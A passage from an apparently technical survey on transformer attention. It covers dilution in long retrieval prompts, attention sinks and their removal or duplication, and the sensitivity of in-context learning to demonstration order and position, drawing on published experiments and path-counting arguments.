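In the earlier formula for one relevant token, $\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \Delta - \log N$, a token can lose weight because $N$ grows or because its lead $\Delta$ shrinks. Gollapudi and colleagues measured both effects in the six heads of layer 19 that carried the retrieval signal. The relevant document had 82% of the weight among 500 documents and 0.18% among 10,000, so the left side of the formula fell by 7.94. The twentyfold increase in documents accounts for $\log 20 \approx 3.00$ of this drop, and the other 4.94 came from a fall in the relevant document's score relative to the rest.

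If the lead had stayed the same, the relevant document's weight would still have fallen a lot, but only to about 19% among 10,000 documents. Dilution in the strict sense therefore directly accounts for 38% of the actual fall on this logarithmic scale.

Dilution may also have contributed to the rest. The key vectors of a document hardly depend on the size of the collection, because the model processes each document separately. The large drop in the relevant document's score must therefore come mostly from a change in the query vector. That vector depends on what earlier layers wrote at the final position, and dilution in those layers could have added irrelevant content to it. The measurements do not show whether this happened, and the larger number of similar documents would also reduce the average lead.

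Some heads still gave the right document the highest score when the model answered incorrectly. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 did so for 33% of questions, while the model produced the correct code for 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, the figures were 8% and 0.2%. One table in the paper gives 100% for the heads at 10,000 documents, which conflicts with the paper's text and with the collapse in the measured scores. Ties may explain the discrepancy, because the opening token has the same key vector in every document, so a head that scores this token highest gives every document the same score.

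### What the remedies repair

Gollapudi and colleagues then tried three changes aimed at dilution. They trained one version of the model with an extra learned constant in the softmax denominator, and another with attention scores multiplied by $\log N$ and a learned factor, as in Scalable-Softmax. They also tried ranking the documents by their attention scores in layer 16 and keeping only the top 256 in later layers. The next table shows how often each version found the right document in the largest collections.

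| Version | Natural Questions, 8,607 documents (%) | MS MARCO, 10,000 documents (%) | HotpotQA, 10,000 documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Extra constant | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Scores scaled with $\log N$ | 30.3 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| Shortlist of 256 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Scaling and shortlist | 34.3 | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Search model | 39.6 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for some of these results: 17.8% for scaling on MS MARCO, and 20.0% on MS MARCO and 74.5% on HotpotQA for scaling with a shortlist. The differences don't affect the comparison.)

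Like a no-op sink, the extra constant can't raise one document's attention weight relative to another's. Gollapudi and colleagues switched it off during the tests, so their figures reflect only its effect on training. Switching it on raised the MS MARCO result from 2.5% to 2.8%.

Scaling and shortlisting closed most of the gap to the search model, as expected if competition in the softmax caused the extra failure. They did not restore the accuracy seen with small collections, except partly on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO, the shortlist contained the right document for 96% of questions, yet the model chose it only 18.8% of the time. The remaining difficulty is mainly in telling similar documents apart.

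Another possible explanation for the shortlist's success is that it contains 256 documents, as many as the model saw in training, and so returns the later layers to a familiar number of documents. Scaling the scores recovered much of the loss without reducing the number of documents, so unfamiliar size is less likely to be the only cause. But even with scaling, the relevant document had only 1.9% of the weight in the retrieval heads.

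Scaling also helped little in a harder test, where the model had to use short biographies to answer questions such as who likes Joshua trees. With 10,000 biographies, the unmodified model found a correct one for 0.1% of questions. This rose to 1.3% with scaling and 13.5% with scaling and a shortlist, compared with 2.9% for the search model.

### From documents back to demonstrations

In these retrieval collections, one or two documents contain the answer and all the others are distractions. The results therefore apply mainly to prompts in which a single demonstration holds the answer. They apply less to sorting film reviews, where many demonstrations can support the same label. The rising accuracy that Bertsch and colleagues found fits this difference.

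The retrieval errors were also not systematic in the sense used here. With 10,000 documents, the model still produced 78 different codes for 100 questions, even though the outputs of layer 19 for different questions had become more alike as the collection grew, which might have led it to give the same answer every time. The average cosine similarity of those outputs rose from 0.47 to 0.90. The size of the collection therefore predicted that the model would fail, but not which document it would choose.

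In a classification prompt, dilution could shift errors towards the more common label, as the earlier derivation predicts. The studies by Yuan and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues report accuracy, which doesn't show the direction of the errors. One could test for the shift by increasing the number of demonstrations, keeping the proportion of labels fixed, and counting the errors in each direction. If the errors moved towards the common label and a higher weight on the test input reversed the shift, that would link dilution to a systematic in-context error.

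## What goes wrong when the first-token sink is lost, copied or misplaced

Researchers have removed attention sinks from trained models, duplicated them, created them in the wrong place and weakened them. These experiments are among the most direct tests of whether a sink causes a particular error, but they also put the model in conditions unlike its training, which alone can make it fail. A good control keeps the unfamiliar conditions and changes only the sink.

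### Removing the first tokens

As a model generates text, it caches the key and value vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A sliding-window cache saves memory by keeping only the latest tokens, so it eventually drops the first ones. Xiao and colleagues compared caches of equal size that held either recent tokens alone or recent tokens plus the first token or the first four. The table gives perplexity on long books.

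| Model | Recent tokens only | With the first token | With the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| MPT 7B | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,360 | 11.9 | 9.6 |

In Llama 2 13B, where perplexity was 5.40 with the first four tokens, it was 5,158 without them.

The no-op account suggests why. Removing a no-op sink with weight $a$ multiplies every other weight in the head by $1/(1-a)$. If a head had 99% of its weight on the sink, its output becomes 100 times as large, although that output isn't useful. If this happens in many heads, later layers receive a lot of noise.

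Xiao and colleagues also tested keeping only the recent tokens but recomputing all their vectors at each step, as if the text began there. The first token in the window could then attend only to itself, so it could become a new sink. Perplexity was about as low as with the original first tokens in the cache. The cache that failed, which was not recomputed, held if anything more information about the earlier text, because the model had computed its vectors while attending to tokens that were later dropped. Forgetting the start of the book therefore does not explain the failure.

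The collapse therefore comes from losing the sink, at least in models that depend on one. Models probably differ in how much they depend on it, since perplexity rose by about half in Falcon and 350-fold in Llama 2 7B. Training can also increase this dependence. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a special sink token at the start of every text, and its perplexity rose from 18 to 1,235 when the cache dropped that token. In a similar model without the special token, perplexity rose from 18 to 28 when the cache dropped the first four tokens.

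Losing the first tokens harms answers just as severely. Xiao and colleagues gave Llama 2 chat models a continuous stream of multiple-choice science questions and answers, so recent questions served as demonstrations. On the easier set, the 70-billion-parameter model got 91.3% right when it saw each question separately, 91.4% with the first four tokens in the cache and 0.1% without them. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model had stopped producing usable answers, rather than developed a preference for wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues describe its outputs as random.

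In *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the perplexity test on streams of 128,000 tokens with a cache of 2,048. Perplexity rose to 5.4 times its starting value when the cache dropped the first tokens, and to 1.04 times when it kept four of them. They do not name the model, so the result is weak evidence of how far current models depend on their sinks.

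They also tested whether the model could recall random facts with four possible answers. With four sink tokens in the cache, recall was 97–98% while the fact was still there, but only 26%, close to chance, when the fact was twice the cache length away. Recall was no better without the sink tokens. On a long prompt of film reviews, a model without a sink may therefore produce nonsense, while a model with one can write fluently but without using any demonstration that the cache has dropped.

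### Giving every block its own sink

The windows in MateICL are an example of parallel context encoding, which processes blocks of a prompt separately. This saves computation and removes any order among the blocks, but the test input may attend to dozens of first-token sinks instead of one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B without further training. The next table gives average accuracy on five classification datasets for prompts of three lengths.

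| Blocks | About 4,000 tokens (%) | About 8,000 tokens (%) | About 16,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary attention) | 55.2 | 66.0 | 72.2 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 57.2 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 29.2 | 44.4 | 60.2 |
| 16 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 46.4 |
| 32 | 10.8 | 17.4 | 33.6 |
| 64 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 19.8 |

With 64 blocks and 8,000 tokens, accuracy also fell from 55.2% to 4.2% for Mistral 7B and from 42.8% to 5.6% for Qwen2 7B.

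Extra sinks could do this by reducing the attention weight a matching token gets. In the earlier example, a matching token with a score of 12.2 got 95% of the weight against a sink with a score of 9.2. If there were 64 copies of that sink, each scoring as high as the original, the token would get only 24%. Its score would have to rise by $\log 64$, or about 4.2, to get 95% again. Tasks that depend on one strong match should therefore be affected most. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that recall of single facts from 8,000 tokens fell from 99.5% to zero with 32 blocks.

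The classification results are harder to interpret because accuracy depended more on the length of the blocks than on their number. With blocks of about 250 tokens, accuracy was 21.0%, 17.4% and 19.8% for 16, 32 and 64 blocks. Copied sinks could produce this pattern, since the number of matching demonstrations grows in proportion to the number of sinks as the prompt gets longer. But short blocks also limit how many other demonstrations each one can attend to. The small losses with long blocks agree with the findings of Bertsch and colleagues, whose models still performed well when demonstrations attended only to others in the same block.

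To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and colleagues put a shared prefix, such as a one-line instruction, in front of all the blocks. Every block could attend to it, so no block had a first token of its own. The blocks remained separate and still used overlapping position numbers. Accuracy improved, particularly with many blocks, and in preliminary tests even a prefix of line breaks worked. The extra sinks therefore probably caused part of the damage. Zhang and colleagues plot the gains without giving exact figures. The gains were smaller in Qwen2, which they suggest is less influenced by sinks.

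They do give figures for a second remedy, which lets the test input attend only to the highest-scoring blocks. Selecting 5 of 64 blocks raised accuracy on the 8,000-token prompts from 10.8% to 36.0%, still far below the 66.0% with ordinary attention. Selecting 10 gave only 28.6%. This method removes most of the copied sinks but also most of the demonstrations, which reduces dilution as well, so we can't tell from these results which of the two matters.

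Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to unusually high attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. In plain text prediction, entropy correlated with performance at about 0.95. But a head that splits its attention across 64 no-op sinks has much higher entropy than one with a single sink, even if both heads output almost nothing. High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that the model is using irrelevant text.

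The copied sinks are only part of the problem, because processing blocks separately also seems to degrade the value vectors. In a further test, the model used key vectors from ordinary attention and value vectors from the separate blocks. On tasks other than plain text prediction, this combination did not always beat the two remedies.

### Mistaking a repeated word for the first token

Some models write unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat a single word many times. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the way Llama 2 recognises the first token. Heads in its first attention layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself. The resulting output activates a few neurons in an early feed-forward network, which add the huge entries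 typical of first tokens to the hidden state.

A long run of one word produces nearly the same output. Suppose that $k$ other tokens come first, followed by $n$ copies of the word. The copies have identical value vectors in the first layer, so it makes no difference how a head divides its weight among them. Only the $k$ earlier tokens can distinguish the run from a single first token, and the dilution bound limits their combined weight to

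$$\frac{k\,e^{\delta}}{k+n}$$

where $\delta$ is the head's score spread. As $n$ grows, this approaches zero. Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's vector approaches that of the same word standing alone, and that this holds after the whole transformer, not just its first layer. Dilution thus makes the model treat later tokens as first tokens, and they become sinks.

Creating a sink took about 450 repeats in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons responsible, the huge entries shrank at both the true first token and the repeated ones.

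They then devised a patch that stops only the misplaced sinks. At every position after the first, it fixes a sink neuron's activity to its value at the second token, so the first token keeps its sink. In their examples, the patched model no longer drifted into unrelated text. Across three models and five standard benchmarks, the patch changed scores by between −1.8 and +1.0 points, and Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five.

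Unfamiliar input can't explain this result by itself, since the patched model received the same long runs and did not fail. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a sink can cause failures than the cache experiment, which shows only that models need one. However, Yona and colleagues demonstrated the repair on examples and did not report how often it works. The mechanism is also not universal, since repeating "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks in Llama 2, and the first-layer details were specific to that model.

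The length of a run of identical tokens helps predict when the model will fail, but not what it will write. Few-shot prompts also rarely contain runs of hundreds of tokens. The closest case so far is the padding experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Checking the blank spaces in that experiment for huge entries would show whether they became sinks in the same way.

### Weakening sinks in the middle of the text

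The first three experiments involved missing, surplus or misplaced sinks, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, asked whether the sinks that normally form later in a prompt also do harm. They counted a token as a sink if it received more than five times the average attention weight. In Llama 2 7B chat, 48% of the sinks they found across 18 datasets were beginning-of-sequence tokens, 29% were full stops and 19% were line breaks.

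Attention calibration leaves the first token's weight unchanged and multiplies the weight on each later sink by 0.4. It redistributes the removed weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Applying it to one head at a time improved accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in about 77% of cases, and the worst loss was 0.39 points. All the cases were compared with the same baseline score, so if that score was slightly low by chance, many of them would look like improvements.

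The full method first finds the heads that benefit from calibration, using up to 1,000 held-out examples per dataset, then calibrates those heads together. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice datasets rose by 0.3 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and the number of demonstrations. The largest average gain was from 61.9% to 69.2%, in Llama 30B without demonstrations. Accuracy fell on some datasets, by 1.2 points on BoolQ in the 7B model and by 1.1 on ARC-Easy in the 13B model. It also fell by 1.8 points on CB in Llama 30B, but that is only one question out of 56.

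Calibration could have produced the gains even if the sinks were no-ops that had not misled the model. If such a sink has half of a head's weight, calibration cuts its share to 20% and raises that of the other tokens from 50% to 80%. The head's output becomes 1.6 times as large, but the relative weights of the other tokens stay the same. Yu and colleagues may therefore have found and strengthened heads that are useful for a task. If a line break instead held a summary of a demonstration, calibration would remove information, which could explain why some heads did worse.

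A comparison on MMLU supports the idea that the gain comes from strengthening useful heads. Llama 2 7B chat scored 46.50% normally and 46.82% with calibration. When Yu and colleagues instead shared the freed weight equally among the other tokens, the score was 46.49%. If the sinks were causing wrong answers, taking weight from them should have raised the score here too, unless the extra weight on irrelevant tokens cancelled the benefit. Moving weight towards the sinks lowered the score to 46.21%. All these differences are small enough for chance to play a part.

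The results with demonstrations are more relevant to in-context learning. The next table gives the average gain from calibration in percentage points.

| Demonstrations | Multiple choice, 7B | Classification, 7B | Multiple choice, 13B | Classification, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

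Calibration tends to help less as demonstrations are added, although Yu and colleagues chose the heads using prompts without demonstrations, and those may not be the right heads for longer prompts. In the 7B model, adding one demonstration lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 62.1% to 57.9%. Calibration raised it only to 59.4%, and it helped about as much when there was no demonstration. The loss from adding a demonstration therefore seems to have little to do with the sinks that calibration weakens.

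## How much the order of demonstrations changes the answer

In the film-review prompt, the negative demonstration is between two positive ones. Swapping it with a neighbour changes the order of the demonstrations. Moving all three lines, unchanged, after the new review changes the position of the whole block. If the answer depended on a single demonstration, the position of that one might matter wherever the others were. All three effects are called order sensitivity or position bias, but they differ in size and in how predictable the errors are.

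### Rearranging a few film reviews

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and tried every order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. With one pair of reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

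Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found the same range in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Larger models were more stable on some tasks. In the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% in the next smallest GPT-2. When Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

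### Three biases and a correction

Zhao and colleagues traced much of this instability to three biases. Majority-label bias favours the label that occurs most often in the prompt, and recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. Common-token bias favours answers that were frequent in the training text. For example, GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries under "book" 11 times as often as under "artist", although the classes were equally common.

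GPT-3 could favour the label of the most recent demonstration over the majority label. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, it answered "negative" almost 90% of the time. It showed the same recency bias when recalling facts, repeating the answers from the first two demonstrations about 8 percentage points too often and those from the last two 14 and 16 points too often, respectively.

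Both of these biases are systematic errors in the sense used here, because one can tell from the prompt which label each favours. But they don't explain everything. With the two-review prompt, one order worked well and the other failed, whereas recency alone should have produced similar errors in opposite directions. A constant preference for "negative" could explain the difference, by cancelling recency in one order and adding to it in the other.

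The correction, contextual calibration, measures the combined bias by replacing the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Let $p_y$ be the probability of label $y$ for the real test input and $\bar p_y$ its probability for the empty one. The calibrated answer is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{p_y}{\bar p_y}$$

With two labels, this calibration moves the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to $\bar p_{\text{positive}}$. In one example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, so a review rated 60% positive would count as negative. Across five random sets of four film reviews, calibration raised the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 59.1% to 79.9%, but that of the largest model only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

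When Lu and colleagues applied calibration to GPT-2, accuracy rose but still varied widely between orders. If order only shifted the threshold, calibration should have made all orders about equally accurate. Either "N/A" is a poor measure of the shift, or order also affects how well the model separates positive reviews from negative ones.

Lu and colleagues found that most failing orders made the model give one label far too often, but they could not predict which label patterns would fail. When they ranked the six ways of arranging two positive and two negative labels, the ranking differed between models almost at random. If all models shared a recency bias, the patterns ending in two identical labels should have ranked near the bottom every time. The test is weak, because it used one set of four reviews and a ranking of six items is noisy, but it is a reason not to assume that GPT-3's recency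 bias holds for other models.

### Newer models and individual answers

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic recent comparison, tested models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano with 8 to 28 demonstrations. It ran each of ten sets of demonstrations in ten different orders. Reordering a set produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 points, almost as much as swapping in different demonstrations (2.3 points). A standard deviation of 2.0 points usually puts the best and worst of ten orders about 6 points apart.

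This is far from the 39-point range in GPT-3. On AG News, a news-sorting task used in both studies, the standard deviation averaged 2.7 points in the newer models, compared with 7.3 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. This doesn't show that being newer makes a model more stable, because the largest GPT-3 was already at 1.7 and the newer study used more demonstrations. Larger models aren't always more stable either. Order sensitivity fell from 2.2 to 1.2 points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models but rose from 1.8 to 2.8 between Llama 3 models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 nano's order sensitivity was above average, at 2.3 points.

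At least some orders must push many answers the same way, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Li and colleagues used 500 test inputs. If each order turned answers right or wrong independently for each input, the standard deviation of accuracy could be at most $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or 2.2 points, even if every answer were a coin toss. The average standard deviation was 2.7 points on both AG News and DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. A bias towards one label would produce such shifts, as would an order that made the model worse at the task in general.

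The effects are much larger when the order can be chosen separately for each test input. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, tried every order of two to six demonstrations to find the one that lowered Llama 3 8B's score most on each input. The worst order cut the score to half its average or less for over 50% of inputs on one task and over 80% on another. Adding demonstrations raised the average score but could lower the worst one.

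Part of that decline comes from the number of possible orders, which rises from 24 with four demonstrations to 720 with six. If each order had an independent 1% chance of producing a bad answer, the search would find one for 21% of inputs with four demonstrations and for nearly all with six. The result shows that an adversary can exploit order, but not that errors have a common direction.

Models may also have an internal recency bias that barely shows in their answers. Gao and Gao found about two dozen attention heads in Qwen3-4B that counteract the most recently seen label. Disabling them left the model biased towards that label. The visible bias is then the difference between opposing effects, so it could easily vary between models.

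### Order in many-shot prompts

Lu and colleagues found no reliable decline in order sensitivity as they added demonstrations to GPT-2 prompts, which held at most about a thousand tokens. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that order sensitivity does fade in longer prompts for classification. Bertsch and colleagues and Baek and colleagues (2025) had found the same earlier. Dilution could contribute, because each demonstration's weight shrinks, but so could averaging over more evidence.

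By contrast, Chung and colleagues report that when the demonstrations are worked solutions to maths problems, order matters more as their number grows. The next table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, over five random orders. The last column is for 90 demonstrations in geometry and 128 in number theory.

| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
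| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only Qwen2.5 shows a steady rise. Five orders give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The figures do show that order still matters at this length, especially for Llama. Llama's standard deviation dropped to between 0.7 and 1.6 points when the demonstrations used solutions it had generated itself, all with wrong final answers.

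Chung and colleagues can partly predict which orders give more accurate answers, but not which wrong answer the model will give. They turn each demonstration into a vector and measure how sharply the path through these vectors bends from one demonstration to the next. In 16 comparisons using the same demonstrations, the smoother order always beat one with sharp bends. On geometry with 16 demonstrations, GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, scored 80.4% with the smoother order and 72.7% with the other. With 128 demonstrations, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%, so order mattered less in the longer prompt.

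### Moving the whole block

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and moved them as a block. They placed the block at the start or end of the system prompt (the general instructions before the user's message), at the start of the user's message, or at the end of that message, after the test input. They tested ten models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks. The averages below cover all ten models on AG News and two multiple-choice exams, ARC and MMLU.

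| Position of the block | AG News (%) | ARC (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of system prompt | 80.4 | 79.5 | 68.9 |
| End of system prompt | 80.5 | 81.0 | 69.5 |
| Start of user's message | 79.6 | 79.7 | 68.7 |
| After the test input | 77.3 | 74.0 | 45.2 |

Cobbina and Zhou describe the pattern as primacy, with earlier positions doing better. The table supports something narrower, namely that the block should come before the test input. The three positions before it did not differ significantly on MMLU. (Results on a fourth task, MNLI, can't settle the matter, because accuracy was close to the one-in-three chance level everywhere.)

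The paper gives the largest change in accuracy as 20 points in one place and 50 in another, but its results include a drop of 89 points. Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model scored 94% on MMLU with the block of demonstrations at the very start of the prompt and 5% with it after the test input. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. A prompt that ends with solved examples no longer makes clear what the model should answer. Without that position, the largest gap on the four tasks scored by accuracy is 14 points, for Mistral's 8×7B model on ARC.

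Answers changed more often than you would expect from the accuracy figures. Moving the block of demonstrations from its usual place at the start of the user's message flipped up to 45.5% of Qwen 1.5B's answers on AG News. On MNLI, moving it to the start of the system prompt flipped over 20% of Llama 3 3B's answers and under 10% of Llama 3 70B's. The flip rates of nearly 100% for summaries are less meaningful, because a modest change in word overlap with the reference counted as a flip.

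Larger models usually lost less when the demonstrations followed the test input. On MMLU, compared with putting the demonstrations at the start of the user's message, Llama 3 3B lost 34 points, Llama 3 70B lost 4 and Qwen 72B lost none. Mistral was an exception, as its 8×7B model lost 44 points and its 7B model lost 17. On school maths problems, Llama 3 70B did better with the demonstrations last, scoring 41.9 for overlap with the reference answer, against 12.1 or less in the other positions. One can therefore predict that a small model will do worse with the demonstrations last, but Cobbina and Zhou did not report which wrong answers it would favour.

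### Moving the one item that matters

When a single item holds the answer, a position bias can decide whether the model uses it. The closest evidence concerns retrieved passages rather than demonstrations. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using several text passages. Wrong answers most often came from the first or second passage, so the order of the passages predicts which wrong answer the model gives. Passages are usually ordered by their similarity to the question, so the experiment separated the effect of position from that of similarity. The model took its answer from the least relevant wrong passage 73 times when that passage came first, but from the most relevant one only 7 times when it came ninth.

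Other work on 2026 models also finds primacy. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured a consistent preference for earlier items in Gemma 4, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88 nats across conditions. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many instances to process in one prompt and varied where the majority signal appeared. Accuracy was generally highest when that signal came first, and over half the models did worst when it was in the middle. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was at least 40 points in every model and about 90 in Llama 4 Maverick. These arrangements deliberately grouped the evidence, so the gaps between random orders would probably be smaller.

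GPT-3 favoured labels near the end of the prompt, while these newer models favour the earliest items. The tasks differ as well as the models, so this isn't evidence that training has replaced recency with primacy. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) suggests that both can arise in the same model, with recency coming from what the training data requires and primacy largely from processing text in one direction.

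## How the causal mask and position encoding make order matter

Because of the causal mask, the first demonstration in the film-review prompt can't attend to the other two, while the third can attend to both. Swapping the first and third therefore changes the information available to each, as well as their positions. "A warm and funny film" now comes last, so its vectors can pick up information from the other two reviews. The vectors for "The whole cast is superb", which now comes first, no longer can.

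The causal mask may also explain why models did worse when all the demonstrations came after the test input. In that order, the model encodes the test input without attending to any demonstration, and only the last few tokens can combine information from both. Cobbina and Zhou cite induction heads and a general preference for early text as other likely causes of position bias.

### Counting paths through two layers

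To simplify the prompt, let each demonstration be a single token, with a beginning-of-sequence token in front and the final colon at the end. Information travels from a demonstration to the colon along paths that visit one position per layer. With two layers there is one stop on the way, which can be any position from the demonstration itself to the colon. The first demonstration has four such paths. Its information can stay in place for a layer, pass through the second or third demonstration, or go straight to the colon and stay there. The third demonstration has only two paths. In general, a token $x$ positions before the last one has $x+1$ paths through two layers, and through $L$ layers it has

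$$\binom{L-1+x}{x}$$

Paths also differ in weight. The next table gives each token's share of the vector at the colon, assuming that every token attends equally to all the tokens the mask allows and that the network consists only of attention.

| Token | Paths (two layers) | Share after one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of sequence | 5 | 20% | 46% | 67% |
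| First demonstration | 4 | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| Second demonstration | 3 | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| Third demonstration | 2 | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| Colon | 1 | 20% | 4% | 1% |

The first demonstration has 2.9 times the share of the third after two layers and 6.9 times after three, although no head gave it more weight than the other demonstrations. The beginning-of-sequence token gains even more.

Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, point out that a token controls only the direct path. The colon can give the first demonstration a low weight, but it can't separately remove the information from it that later demonstrations already carry. Lee and Clark trained models to put less weight on tokens resembling the one just before the current position, reasoning that indirect paths already carry those tokens' information. In a test with a five-digit number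 hidden in 1,216 tokens of text, an ordinary model with 450 million parameters did worst when the number was in the middle. The modified model did better at every depth and had no such dip. This result is consistent with their explanation, but the change also alters the direct weights, and both models were trained on sequences of only 1,024 tokens, shorter than the test text.

### Stacked attention favours the start

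Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this drift towards the start does not require even attention. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, and let $P = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(1)}$. The entry $P_{ij}$ adds up all the paths from token $j$ to token $i$, each weighted by the product of its attention weights. As the number of layers grows, $P_{i1}$ approaches one for every token $i$, and for later tokens

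$$P_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^{L-1}$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between zero and one.

Tracing the information backwards as a random walk shows why. The walk starts at the colon and, at each layer, jumps to a visible token with a probability equal to that token's attention weight. The first token attends only to itself, so a walk that reaches it never leaves. If the scores are bounded, softmax gives every visible token some minimum weight, so the walk has another chance of reaching the first token at each layer.

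The proof assumes one attention head per layer, with no feed-forward networks, residual connections or position encoding. It also assumes that the query and key matrices are bounded in size and that the value matrices don't make vectors grow without limit. If the prompt has a beginning-of-sequence token, every demonstration's share goes to zero in the limit, so none has an advantage there. But the upper bound falls faster for later demonstrations, and in the table above the first demonstration's lead over the third grows with depth.

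Position encodings can pull the other way. For ALiBi with a penalty of $m$ per token of distance and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues show that a token at distance $x$ has a total weight, up to constant factors, of

$$\binom{L-1+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The binomial, which is the number of paths from before, grows with distance, while the exponential shrinks. Their product peaks at a distance of about $(L-1)/(e^m-1)$. With 32 layers and $m = 0.1$, that is 295 tokens back. More layers move the peak towards the start of the prompt, and a larger $m$ moves it towards the end. The constant factors could also shift the peak, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than the exact position. The product has only one peak, and when it lies inside the prompt, the curve is the opposite of the U-shape that researchers often measure.

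Rotary encoding (RoPE), which most current open models use, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to position. Wu and colleagues analyse only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions and assume that the angle between the query and key vectors is small before rotation. The weight in one layer then falls roughly as $e^{-c x^2\theta^2}$, where $x$ is the distance in tokens and $\theta$ is about 1/10,000 per token. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, $x^2\theta^2$ is only 0.01. Unless $c$ is large, this decay barely offsets the growing number of paths within a short few-shot prompt.

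The experiments tested a simple form of in-context learning, in which small attention-only networks were given eight labelled items and had to label a new item that matched one of them. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. The trained networks still favoured earlier items whichever encoding they used, and the bias grew with more layers. Both encodings reduced the bias, and the ALiBi-style penalty reduced it more than RoPE. A U-shape appeared only when the matching item in the training data was always the first or the last. In that case, a network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour the first item and never the last. The training data therefore also affect the bias, but the mask makes a preference for the first item easier to learn than a preference for the last.

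### Residual connections keep the end in view

Deep language models don't lose everything but the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, address it by including the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector forward. They replace the attention matrix of layer $l$ with

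$$R^{(l)} = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l A^{(l)}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_l$ is the share that comes from attention. In the backward walk, this means staying in place with probability $1-\lambda_l$ at each layer and jumping otherwise.

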